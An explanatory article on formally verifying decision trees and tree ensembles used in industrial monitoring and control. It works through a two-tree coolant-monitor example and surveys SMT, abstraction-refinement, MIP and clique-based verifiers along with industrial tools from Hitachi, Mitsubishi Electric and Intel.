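# Formal verification of decision trees and tree ensembles in industrial control and plant monitoring

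## What a tree model is and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of a tree model means proving by computer that a decision tree, or a set of them, has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Engineers train these models on recorded data and use them to control machines, detect faults and raise alarms in physical systems. A tree model is suited to proof because it divides its inputs into finitely many regions and has one fixed output in each. The verifier, the program that does the proving, can therefore check a whole region at once. It either proves the property or produces an input that violates it.

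Verifying tree models is part of formal methods, the use of logic and mathematics to guarantee that software is correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces the field to work on program proofs in the late 1960s, and the aviation industry now uses formal methods on flight software. Researchers began applying them to machine-learned models much later, and most of that research concerns neural networks. At first, researchers did not focus on single decision trees because they were so much easier to verify. Sets of many trees are harder to verify, and by 2021 a small but growing number of methods dealt with them.

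### Decision trees, forests and boosted trees

A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons that ends in an output. Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* defines a tree recursively as either a leaf, which holds a value, or a node, which holds a comparison xᵢ < α and two smaller trees, where xᵢ is an input and α is a fixed threshold. To evaluate the tree, a program starts at the top node, goes left where the comparison is true and right where it is false, and returns the value of the leaf it reaches. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, by Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, uses ≤ instead of <. A reading exactly on a threshold then takes the other branch, so a verifier has to follow the convention of the software that runs the model.

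In a small invented example, a coolant monitor consisting of two trees reads a temperature between 250 and 400 °C and a flow between 0 and 100% of its maximum.

- Tree 1 outputs −0.5 if the temperature is below 330 °C. Otherwise it outputs 0.7 if the flow is below 60%, and 0.2 if not.
- Tree 2 outputs 0.6 if the flow is below 40%. Otherwise it outputs −0.4 if the temperature is below 350 °C, and 0.1 if not.

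The monitor adds the two outputs and raises an alarm when the sum is above 0. For instance, at 360 °C and 50% flow, the trees output 0.7 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.8 and the monitor raises an alarm.

A set of trees whose outputs a program adds or averages is a tree ensemble. One reason to use many trees is overfitting: a single tree can follow its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. A random forest counters this by averaging. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define the forest made of trees t₁ to tₙ as

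f(x) = (t₁(x) + … + tₙ(x)) / n.

The training program builds each tree from a random sample of the data and usually considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split. The trees therefore make somewhat different errors, and averaging their outputs cancels some of them.

Gradient-boosted trees come from a different procedure. The training program builds them one after another and fits each new tree to reduce the errors that the earlier trees leave. The model's output is a plain sum,

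f(x) = β₀ + t₁(x) + … + tₙ(x),

where β₀ is a constant, the base score. The coolant monitor has this form with β₀ = 0. Boosted trees are typically shallow, with perhaps 2 to 10 levels of comparisons, and make up for it in number, while the trees of a forest are often much deeper.

Once trained, forests and boosted trees are nearly the same, so one verifier can handle both. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the popular boosted-tree library XGBoost, describes them as "really the same models" that differ only in how they are trained. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cover both with one formula, f(x) = p(t₁(x) + … + tₙ(x)), where p is whatever the software does to the sum. For a forest, p divides the sum by n, and for boosted trees that predict a quantity, it leaves the sum unchanged.

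Many industrial models are classifiers: they have to name a class, such as "fault" or "no fault", rather than a quantity. The number that the ensemble computes before this last step is its score. With two classes, a boosted model usually turns the score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 becomes a probability of one half, and the coolant monitor's 0.8 becomes about 0.69. An alarm at "probability above one half" is therefore the same thing as an alarm at "score above 0", and a verifier can work with the score and ignore the exponential. With m classes the ensemble computes a score yₖ for each class k, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

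pₖ = e^(yₖ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₘ)).

The classifier picks the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest score.

In the original random forest, each tree votes for a class. The widely used Python library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' class probabilities, according to its guide *Ensembles*. The two methods can give different answers. If three trees put the probability of a fault at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the vote is two to one for "no fault", but the average is about 0.57, which gives "fault". A proof about the voting version would therefore not carry over to the averaging one.

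### Why the inputs fall into boxes

Each comparison in these trees tests a single input, so the path to a leaf is a list of conditions such as "temperature at least 330 °C" and "flow below 60%". Together, these conditions restrict each input to one interval and define a region called a box, which is a rectangle for two inputs and its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. Every combination of input values follows exactly one path, so a tree's boxes cover the whole input range without overlapping.

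The same holds for an ensemble. For any choice of one leaf from each tree, the inputs that reach all the chosen leaves are those in the overlap of the leaves' boxes, which is either a smaller box or empty. No tree changes its output within that overlap, so the score is constant there. The coolant monitor has two trees with three leaves each, which gives nine combinations.

| Tree 1 output | Tree 2 output | Inputs that lead to both | Score |
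|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | below 330 °C, flow below 40% | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | below 330 °C, flow 40% or more | −0.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | none (below 330 °C and at least 350 °C) | impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 330 °C or more, flow below 40% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 330 °C to below 350 °C, flow 40% to below 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 350 °C or more, flow 40% to below 60% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | none (flow at least 60% and below 40%) | impossible |
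| 0.2 | −0.4 | 330 °C to below 350 °C, flow 60% or more | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 350 °C or more, flow 60% or more | 0.3 |

These seven boxes cover all of the infinitely many pairs of temperature and flow. Larger models have far more boxes. An ensemble of n trees with d levels each has up to 2^(d·n) combinations of leaves, though many are impossible because the trees test the same few inputs. Much of the research on solving methods aims to avoid listing every combination.

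Some trees have conditions that combine several inputs, such as a condition on temperature minus twice the flow. Their regions have slanted edges, so they are not boxes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani leave these trees out because the standard libraries normally split on one input at a time.

The outermost boxes have no outer limit, so the two trees would give a reading of 900 °C the same score as one of 360 °C at the same flow. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* lists among the method's weaknesses that its predictions are piecewise constant and extrapolate badly. The person who sets up the verification therefore has to set the limits, here 250 and 400 °C, and decide how to treat missing readings. Some boosted models in scikit-learn send a missing value down a branch chosen during training, and a proof that covers only numbers between two limits does not cover that case.

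### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a precise statement about a model that a verifier can prove or refute. Most properties of tree models have the form "for every input x in the range X, if x meets one condition, then the score f(x) meets another". Two rules for the coolant monitor have this form, where T is the temperature and q is the flow.

- **R1.** The monitor raises an alarm at 340 °C or more. For every T from 250 to 400 and every q from 0 to 100, if T ≥ 340 then f(T, q) > 0.
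- **R2.** The monitor raises an alarm whenever the flow is below 40%. For every T and q in the same ranges, if q < 40 then f(T, q) > 0.

A counterexample is a specific input that violates the property. For R1, it would be a temperature of at least 340 °C and a flow at which the score is 0 or less. R1 is true only if no such pair exists, so verifiers usually search for one. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, searches with an SMT solver, a general program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be made true. Kumar gives the solver the model and the negation of the rule. If the solver finds values that satisfy both, they are a counterexample, and if it shows that no such values exist, the rule holds throughout the range.

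A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves or finds a counterexample to every property it accepts. Urban and Miné regard soundness as a requirement of all formal methods. Completeness is harder to achieve because no tool can automatically decide correctness for all possible programs. Tree models avoid this difficulty because they have no loops and only finitely many boxes, so a verifier could in principle settle rules like R1 and R2 by checking every box.

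In practice, a verifier may give up completeness for speed. For example, the table shows that the coolant monitor's score never lies between −0.8 and −0.3. A method that saved time by adding up leaf values without checking whether any input reaches both leaves would include −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and would fail to prove this property. Such a method is still sound, because it considers every combination that can occur, but it is incomplete, because it also considers some that cannot. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani start with a shortcut of this type and use the exact analysis only when the shortcut is inconclusive. Urban and Miné use the term "false alarm" for a violation that an incomplete tool reports in a correct program. The term does not refer to plant alarms.

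### Proof and testing

The usual way to assess a machine-learning model is to run it on data not used in training and count the correct answers. Kumar's study shows that this can reveal little about whether a model obeys a given rule. His models predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, from four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), slope, and strength of shaking. As in the coolant monitor, a score above 0 means "yes". The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Kumar trained an ensemble of 100 boosted trees on 5,832 of the sites and tested it on the other 1,459, where it was right 82.5% of the time. He then checked the ensemble against four rules drawn from engineering knowledge. It violated all four, and the solver found each counterexample within a second.

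One of the rules says the model must not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g. Only four of the training sites meet that description, and none of them spread. The counterexample lies at 2.501 km and 0.33 g, with a score of 0.169. A test set drawn from the same earthquake would contain almost no such sites, so even a serious error there would barely change the accuracy. A verifier needs no data from such sites because it analyzes the trees directly.

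A proof does not show how accurate a model is. Kumar retrained the boosted trees under a constraint and proved that stronger shaking never lowered the new model's score, yet that model was right at only 69.3% of the test sites. His proofs also cover only the input range he chose, which includes 7,289 of the 7,291 sites.

### Monitors, controllers and the closed loop

The coolant monitor only reads sensors and reports, while a controller acts on the plant, meaning the physical process or machine. Its output opens a valve, sets a speed or changes a course. Schubert and Höller describe how an ensemble can serve as a controller. Each leaf holds one number per available action, and the program adds up these numbers over all trees and chooses the action with the highest total. In their illustration, three trees contribute 6, 5 and 1 to the first action and 1, 8 and 5 to the second, so the controller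 chooses the second by 14 to 12.

For a controller, rules like R1 cover only part of what matters, because each action changes the inputs that the model receives next. Schilling and colleagues describe this cycle for a single tree. At fixed intervals, the tree receives the plant's current state and returns an action, and the plant evolves under that action, according to its differential equations, until the next reading. The controller and plant form a closed loop, and properties of this loop concern trajectories, meaning the states the plant passes through over time. The standard case is the reach-avoid property, which requires that from every permitted starting state, the system reaches a goal region within a time limit without first entering a forbidden region. A counterexample is then a trajectory rather than a single input, and the verifier needs a mathematical model of the plant as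 well as the trees.

Suppose the two coolant trees opened an emergency valve instead of sounding an alarm. A proof of R1 would show that the valve opens at every reading of 340 °C or more. Whether the temperature then stays below 400 °C would depend on how fast the plant heats up, how strongly the valve cools it and how often the controller takes a reading, none of which the trees describe. Schilling and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a controller as a separate problem from the usual checks on trees, such as whether small changes to an input can alter the output.

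Aircraft collision avoidance is a real example, though with neural networks instead of trees. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn away from others, and the networks from an early prototype became a popular test for verifiers. Urban and Miné describe several tools that proved properties of these networks in isolation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop, which includes the aircraft's movements, was safe, but found many situations that ended in near mid-air collisions, even assuming perfect sensors and manoeuvres.

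## Where tree models are used in industry and why developers want proofs

Equipment makers sell products that run tree models, and researchers train such models on data from real plants. Published accounts seldom name a plant that runs one, so it is hard to say how widely industry uses them.

The effect of a wrong output depends on the model's job. An error in a monitoring model can lead people to overlook a fault or stop a healthy machine, while a controller's error affects the machine directly. Engineers use other models to help choose a design, which they can still test before production.

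### Monitors, controllers and design tools

Wind turbines are a common subject in fault-detection research. Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compared models that predict turbine faults 30 minutes ahead. Random forests and XGBoost models outperformed single decision trees and another form of gradient boosting. They also examined how well the models perform when an attacker falsifies the sensor data. An operator who trusted a forecast based on falsified data could leave a failing turbine running.

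Some monitors run inside the sensor. STMicroelectronics' *ISM330BX* (2024) describes a commercial motion sensor with built-in decision trees. For a similar sensor, the company's tutorial *How to implement an air blower state recognition with IIS2DULPX* shows how to train a tree to tell whether an air blower is off, running slowly, running fast or clogged. In this bench demonstration, the company could produce the fault on demand by blocking the blower with a filter. Few plant owners can deliberately cause faults in their own machines.

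Beckhoff, which makes industrial control computers, sells software that runs a trained model alongside a machine's control program. Beckhoff's *Machine learning models supported* lists decision trees, random forests, and the boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM. The software is generally available, and Beckhoff suggests it for quality control, process monitoring and anomaly detection.

The same software can run a controller. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 Machine Learning* recommends it for open-loop and closed-loop process control because it works in hard real time, meaning that each result arrives before a fixed deadline. Trees suit this well because the number of comparisons is limited. An ensemble of 100 trees with six levels each needs at most 600 for any input. Beckhoff's product pages show that customers can buy software to control a machine with trees, but not how many have done so.

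Most detailed accounts of tree controllers come from research, including work on heating buildings. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues based one of the test problems in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* on logistics at Airbus. The controller moves aircraft parts between Beluga transport planes and a factory, storing them on racks in between. The problem is an abstract version of the real operation, so a proof about it does not cover the operation itself.

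Intel uses models to choose settings for electronic hardware, and its engineers have combined this with formal verification. This is one of the few industrial uses of a verifier for which details have been published.

### Rare faults and the limits of testing

Makers of vehicles, medical equipment and critical infrastructure often have to convince a regulator that a system is safe. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, argue that these organisations cannot yet do so for systems that include machine learning. Current standards often rely on testing and on experts who know which circumstances software needs to be tested in. That knowledge is hard to get when a training program has written the rules instead of a person.

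Mitsubishi Electric (2025), which has developed a verifier for tree ensembles, also cites regulation. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and similar rules elsewhere require companies to manage the risks of AI. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A duty to manage risk gives developers a reason to collect evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to be a proof.

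A more technical reason to want proofs is that serious faults are rare, so training data are thinnest where errors do the most harm. Kumar's earthquake model broke one of its rules where training data were sparse. Wind-turbine data seem to have the same problem. In *Risk Analysis of Wind Turbine Using Machine Learning and AI*, Parekh and Kiran (2025) trained a random forest on records from two sites. It detected only 4% of the fault records at one site and 8% at the other, which they attribute to the shortage of fault examples.

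Their own figures cast doubt on that explanation. At the second site, another of their models predicted a fault for every test record and was right 95% of the time, so 95% of those records carried the fault label and faults were not rare in the test data. The labels may be poor, or the turbines may have changed between the earlier records used for training and the later ones used for testing, and a verifier would not have fixed either problem.

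The case against relying on tests alone is stronger, because it follows from simple statistics. Suppose a model fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

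p ≈ 3/n.

If a model's true failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing n tests without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most once in 10,000 inputs, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number rises to about 47,000. A developer who retrains the model to fix the failure has to run new tests on the new model.

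The wind turbines in Parekh and Kiran's study each produced a record every 10 minutes, so one turbine yields 30,000 records in about 208 days. These don't count as 30,000 independent tests, because neighbouring records are nearly identical. Records from a healthy turbine also can't be used to measure how often a model misses faults. To bound that rate, each test has to be a separate fault. The dataset that Parekh and Kiran used covers 89 years of operation in about 95 files. Even if every file held a separate fault and a model caught them all, the upper bound on its rate of missed faults would still be about 3%.

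A proof avoids this arithmetic, but it needs a rule, and developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write one. An engineer who could state exactly which readings mean a worn bearing would have little need to train a model. Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues (2022) address this difficulty in *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method*, a study from Hitachi. Because a trained model has no full specification, they draw partial rules from human knowledge, ethical constraints and the needs of other components in the system. They accept that this is weaker than ordinary program verification, since meeting these rules shows only that a model is plausible, not that it is correct in the way a program that meets its specification is.

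A proof can therefore rule out a gross error that an engineer can describe, such as a monitor that raises no alarm at a dangerous temperature. Engineers still have to use testing to estimate how often a monitor misses subtle faults, and that testing has the limits described above.

### Whether trees are easier to verify than neural networks

Developers who want a proof can also choose a type of model that is easier to verify. Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate existing neural network controllers, then verified both on the same tasks. The ensembles made decisions of similar quality and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. The speedup came partly from the solver, Veritas, which was built for tree ensembles and beat the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.

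This advantage shrinks as the ensemble grows. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that ten trees with 64 leaves each have about 10¹⁸ combinations of leaves, and that even deciding whether an ensemble's score can exceed 0 is NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast on every large ensemble, although many individual cases may be easy.

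Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how quickly verification time can rise. They checked whether boosted trees that classify handwritten digits would give the same answer if every pixel changed slightly. With trees five levels deep, the check took 70 seconds for 25 trees, 316 seconds for 50 and 13,239 seconds, or nearly four hours, for 75. On a simulated vehicle-collision problem with far fewer inputs, no check took longer than 5 seconds, even with 25 trees up to 15 levels deep. Neither experiment used plant data, but a monitor that reads a few temperatures and flows is probably closer to the collision problem, while one that reads hundreds of vibration measurements may be closer to the digits.

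One response is to change the training. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, uses a restricted class of ensembles for which a program can check robustness, meaning that small changes to the input leave the output the same, in polynomial time. This avoids the worst growth in computing time for that property, but the developer has to accept the restriction before training starts, so it doesn't help with an XGBoost model already running in a plant.

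Choosing trees over neural networks is therefore easiest to justify for a single tree or a small ensemble with few inputs. For anything larger, a developer would have to try a verifier on the actual model.

### Verifiers from Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and Intel

Hitachi's researchers aimed to make verification of larger ensembles affordable. They had already developed a way to find whole ranges of inputs that violate a rule. In the 2022 study, Kuruma and colleagues reduced the model before they gave it to an SMT solver, in two steps:

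- They removed every path that contradicts the rule's condition on the inputs. If a rule concerns only temperatures above 340 °C, for example, no input it covers can reach a leaf for temperatures below 330 °C. This step loses nothing.
- They replaced each tree whose leaf values lie close together with a range from its lowest value to its highest. The solver then has fewer trees to combine, but it also considers outputs that the real tree would not give.

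The second step is sound but can produce false counterexamples. In the coolant monitor, suppose the program replaces Tree 2 with "any value from −0.4 to 0.6". Rule R2 requires an alarm whenever the flow is below 40%. At 300 °C and 30% flow, Tree 1 outputs −0.5, so the solver could assign −0.4 to Tree 2 and report a score of −0.9. The real score is 0.1, and the monitor does raise an alarm. A developer can detect a false counterexample by running the original model on the reported input.

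The Hitachi study is motivated by cyber-physical systems, but its test model predicts American house prices from seven inputs. The model has 100 trees with 779 leaves in total, which gives about 10⁸⁹ combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Kuruma and colleagues checked the model against three rules.

| Rule for the predicted price | Result | Time with an earlier tool | Shortest conclusive time with reduction |
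|---|---|---|---|
| Always below $10 million | Proved | 2,296 s | 101 s |
| Always at least $100,000 | Counterexample found | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| At least $500,000 if the living area is 7,000 square feet or more and the building grade is 12 or more | Proved | 38 s | 13 s |

The first rule allowed a large reduction because its limit was loose, and a tighter limit would have allowed less. The program replaced 40 trees with ranges, which could shift the price by up to $3.6 million, and the price still stayed below $10 million. When it replaced one more tree, the solver returned a false counterexample.

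The counterexample to the second rule is a house with a predicted price of −$223,680. It has 11,105 square feet of living area, but only 5,385 square feet above ground and 75 in the basement. No such house can exist, because the living area is about twice the combined area above ground and in the basement. The same thing can happen in a plant, where physics links the sensor readings to one another. If the developer specifies only a range for each sensor, the verifier will also search combinations of readings that never occur. Devos and colleagues let the user add background knowledge to exclude such cases, but an engineer first has to know the relationships and write them down.

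The house-price study also does not show whether the method stays fast on plant models, which may have many more inputs and may use noisy measurements or averages over time. Nor does it show whether plant engineers could supply rules that catch the expensive errors. Kuruma and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

Mitsubishi Electric announced its verifier in February 2025. The verifier divides the input range into parts and subdivides them as needed. Mitsubishi Electric says its own research found this to be tens to hundreds of times faster than earlier methods. A developer loads a trained ensemble in a browser, enters the expected behaviour and starts the verification with one click. The verifier then reports a pass/fail ratio and draws a risk map, shaded to show how often violations occur under different conditions.

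The method behind the tool comes from Matsunaga and Yoshimura (2024), *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models*. It lists all the violations and summarises the regions where they lie, whereas a solver that stops at the first counterexample gives the developer only one bad input. In tests on four datasets, the method was faster than existing methods and gave better summaries by the measures they used.

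The coolant monitor shows how a pass/fail ratio can be useful but misleading. Rule R1 requires an alarm at 340 °C or more. The monitor breaks this rule when the temperature is from 340 °C to just below 350 °C and the flow is at least 60%, because the score there is −0.2. That region is about 7% of the range that R1 covers, so a ratio based on area would be 93% pass to 7% fail. But if the plant normally runs at high flow, it might pass through that region as it overheats. To estimate the risk, the developer needs to know how often each condition occurs in operation, which the trees do not show.

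Mitsubishi Electric planned demonstrations on AI systems inside and outside the company from its fiscal year 2026, which began in April 2025. The company has also continued to invest in formal methods more broadly, announcing a project with the French research institute Inria that runs from September 2025 to August 2029 (Mitsubishi Electric, 2025). One aim of the project is to check specifications and programs written by generative AI, which is a different problem from verifying tree ensembles.

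Intel's work is closer to everyday engineering. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024), in *SMLP*, describe a tool that Intel has used to analyse and improve analog hardware. The model in this case neither controls nor monitors the hardware. It stands in for it, so that engineers can search for good settings without measuring every possibility. They run or simulate the system on selected inputs, train a model on the results, and ask the tool for settings p such that

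for every p′ within a distance r of p, and every permitted input x, the output M(p′, x) meets the requirement.

Here M is the trained model, and x stands for conditions the engineers cannot choose. The margin r allows for small deviations from the chosen settings, such as variation in manufacturing. The tool proposes a candidate p and searches near it for a counterexample. If the tool finds one, it excludes the region around that counterexample and tries another candidate.

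The published experiments used ten real Intel datasets, five for transmitters and five for receivers, in which the output measures signal quality. The models have about 5 to 20 variables. Brauße and colleagues report that the tool has suggested safe and optimised settings for a number of real devices. This is better evidence of industrial value than tests on house-price or digit data, but it is not specific to trees, because the tool also accepts neural networks and polynomials, and one of the two earlier papers reporting the experiments concerns neural networks.

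The best settings often lie where the model has few training points, so the model may be wrong there even if the proof is correct. Intel's engineers therefore take new measurements of the real system around the proposed settings, retrain the model and repeat the search. They can do this because they can run the hardware or its simulation at any settings they like, whereas the owner of a wind turbine cannot produce gearbox failures on demand to fill gaps in a monitor's training data.

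## How a verifier proves a property of a tree ensemble, and how large a model it can handle

The table for the coolant monitor listed all seven of its boxes, which is enough to settle R1 and R2. Hitachi's house-price model has 10⁸⁹ combinations of leaves, too many to list. Verifiers for larger ensembles have to rule out many combinations at once, or search first where a violation is most likely.

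### Translating the trees for an SMT solver

One approach is to write the model and the rule as a single formula and leave the search to an SMT solver, as Kumar did with his earthquake model. Each tree becomes a set of nested if-then-else terms, with one "if" per comparison. For the coolant monitor, with temperature T and flow q, the terms are

t₁ = if T < 330 then −0.5 else (if q < 60 then 0.7 else 0.2)

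t₂ = if q < 40 then 0.6 else (if T < 350 then −0.4 else 0.1).

The formula also contains the score, s = t₁ + t₂, and the limits on the inputs, 250 ≤ T ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 100. The user then adds the negation of the rule. R1 requires a score above 0 at every temperature of 340 °C or more, so its negation is

T ≥ 340 and s ≤ 0.

If some T and q make all these statements true at once, the solver returns "satisfiable" and those values. For R1 it could return T = 340 and q = 60, which give t₁ = 0.2, t₂ = −0.4 and a score of −0.2. If no such values exist, it returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the rule.

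R2 requires an alarm whenever the flow is below 40%, so its negation is q < 40 and s ≤ 0. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" for this negation. If q < 40, then t₂ is 0.6. The flow is also below 60%, so t₁ is either −0.5 or 0.7, and the score s is either 0.1 or 1.3. Both values contradict s ≤ 0.

An SMT solver typically treats each comparison as a true-or-false choice. It tries a combination of choices, and an arithmetic routine checks whether any input values satisfy them all. No temperature is both below 330 °C and at least 350 °C, for example, so the solver records that conflict and never tries the pair again, whatever it chooses for the other comparisons. In a large ensemble, one recorded conflict can rule out a very large number of combinations.

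The main advantage of this approach is flexibility, because an engineer can add a known relationship between two sensors as one more line of the formula without changing the solver. It is slow, as Jain and colleagues found with Z3, because a general solver makes no special use of the tree structure. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes two tools that reduce the delay by working in parallel. One looks for different counterexamples at the same time, and the other splits the input range into regions and analyses those at the same time.

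### Bounding the score before splitting the inputs

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), handles only tree-based models. It uses abstraction refinement, which means it first bounds the score over a whole region and splits the region only if the bound doesn't show whether the property holds.

To bound the score, the verifier finds the smallest and largest values that each tree can output in the region. The sum of the smallest values is a lower bound on the score, and the sum of the largest is an upper bound. The verifier checks each leaf once, so for 100 trees with 64 leaves each, it checks 6,400 leaves instead of 64¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves.

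The argument that these bounds are sound, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani set out as a theorem, is short. Let mᵢ and Mᵢ be the smallest and largest values that tree i can output in the region. Any input x in the region reaches one of those leaves, so mᵢ ≤ tᵢ(x) ≤ Mᵢ. Adding these inequalities over all n trees gives

m₁ + … + mₙ ≤ t₁(x) + … + tₙ(x) ≤ M₁ + … + Mₙ.

Therefore, no input in the region can produce a score outside the bounds. The bounds may still be too wide, because they also cover combinations of leaves that no single input can reach.

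The theorem also covers any later processing of the sum, provided that raising the sum never lowers the output. Division by n and the sigmoid function both meet this condition. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also include softmax, but their argument doesn't work for it, because raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose two classes each have a score between 0 and 1. Softmax turns the two lower limits into probabilities of one half each, and does the same with the two upper limits, so the method would give a probability of one half in every case. But scores of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 0.73. A verifier can avoid this error by comparing the scores directly.

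VoTE uses the bounds in a loop:

1. It bounds the score over the current region.
2. It gives the region and the bounds to a property checker, a small separate program. The checker returns Pass if every score within the bounds satisfies the property, Fail if none does, and Unsure otherwise.
3. If the answer is Unsure, VoTE takes a tree it hasn't used yet, cuts the region along that tree's boxes, and starts again on each piece.

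The property holds if every piece passes. Once VoTE has split the region along a tree, that tree has a single value in each piece. After VoTE has split along every tree, the ensemble's score is constant in each piece, so the checker can no longer return "unsure". VoTE is therefore complete as well as sound.

R2 needs no cutting. Where the flow is below 40%, Tree 2 always outputs 0.6 and Tree 1 outputs either −0.5 or 0.7, so the score is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the checker returns Pass.

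R1 takes more work. The table follows VoTE through the region it covers, temperatures of 340 °C or more.

| Part of the region | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Bounds on the score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.2 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.3 | Unsure |
| Flow below 60% | 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Pass |
| Flow 60% or more | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.3 | Unsure |
| Flow 60% or more, below 350 °C | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Fail |
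| Flow 60% or more, 350 °C or more | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Pass |

Tree 1 splits the input space at 60% flow, and Tree 2 splits it at 350 °C. In one of the resulting pieces, every input is a counterexample, such as 345 °C at 80% flow. The property holds in the other pieces.

The saving comes from the second row, where one bound settles three of the monitor's boxes. The saving can be much greater in larger ensembles. An earlier version of VoTE, which worked through every possible combination of leaves, took 1,637 seconds to check a forest of 25 trees with up to 15 levels on the vehicle-collision problem. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cut this to 2 seconds by using bounds. For boosted trees that classify handwritten digits, bounds made the check only 1.4 to 4.9 times faster.

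The order of the work also affects speed. In the earlier version, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had VoTE examine the smaller side of each cut first, so that it found impossible combinations sooner. On the digit problem, this made it up to 12 times faster than it was with a fixed order.

### Other ways to search the combinations

Mixed-integer programming turns verification into the optimisation problem of finding the lowest score that any permitted input can produce. Each leaf has a variable that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 if not. Linear constraints allow one leaf per tree and keep the chosen leaves consistent with one another. For R1 the lowest score is −0.2, so the rule fails, whereas a minimum above 0 would have proved it. The method is exact but can be very slow. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used it to find the smallest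 change to an input that alters the predicted class. On a particle-physics dataset the method took 68 minutes per input. Letting the variables take fractional values reduced this only to 50 minutes, and the result guaranteed the predicted class only for changes up to an eighth of the true minimum.

Chen and colleagues' own method took 1.3 seconds on the same dataset and guaranteed 79% of the true distance. It represents each leaf as a point in a graph and joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible combination of leaves is then a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, with one point from each tree. This works because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common region, which isn't true of some other shapes, such as discs. If every pair in a set of intervals on a line overlaps, the interval that starts last must start before any of the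 others ends, so they all have a stretch in common. The same argument applies to boxes, one input at a time.

Listing every clique would take too long for a large ensemble, so the method merges the trees in small groups. It lists the cliques within each group and adds up the groups' highest scores to get an upper bound on the ensemble's score. Merging the groups again tightens the bound. The user can stop after any round and still have a valid, though perhaps loose, bound.

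Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a SAT solver, which works only with true-or-false variables. His tool, TEA (Tree Ensemble Accreditor), encodes the comparisons in each tree, the tree's vote and the count of votes. The solver can't compare numbers, so the encoding also has to include facts such as "below 330 °C implies below 350 °C". Gisolfi reports that TEA is much faster than other verifiers and that it completed checks on 10,500 digit images that VoTE could not. The encoding is for forests in which each tree casts one vote, so it doesn't fit the coolant monitor, whose trees add unequal amounts to a score, or forests from scikit-learn, which average probabilities.

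*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a verifier based on a program analysis technique called abstract interpretation. The technique runs a program on a description of many inputs at once, and Silva describes these inputs with boxes. Boxes suit ordinary trees because a comparison such as T < 330 splits a box into two smaller boxes without losing information. For trees that compare combinations of inputs, the same method could use shapes with slanted sides.

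With several classes, Silva eliminates any class whose highest possible score is below another's lowest. For example, if four classes have scores of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third can win. When a check fails, Silva returns a whole region of counterexamples. In one case, a forest of 100 trees correctly classified an image of a 7, but after changes of at most one brightness level per pixel, it gave 2 and 7 equal scores, so the answer would depend on how the software breaks ties.

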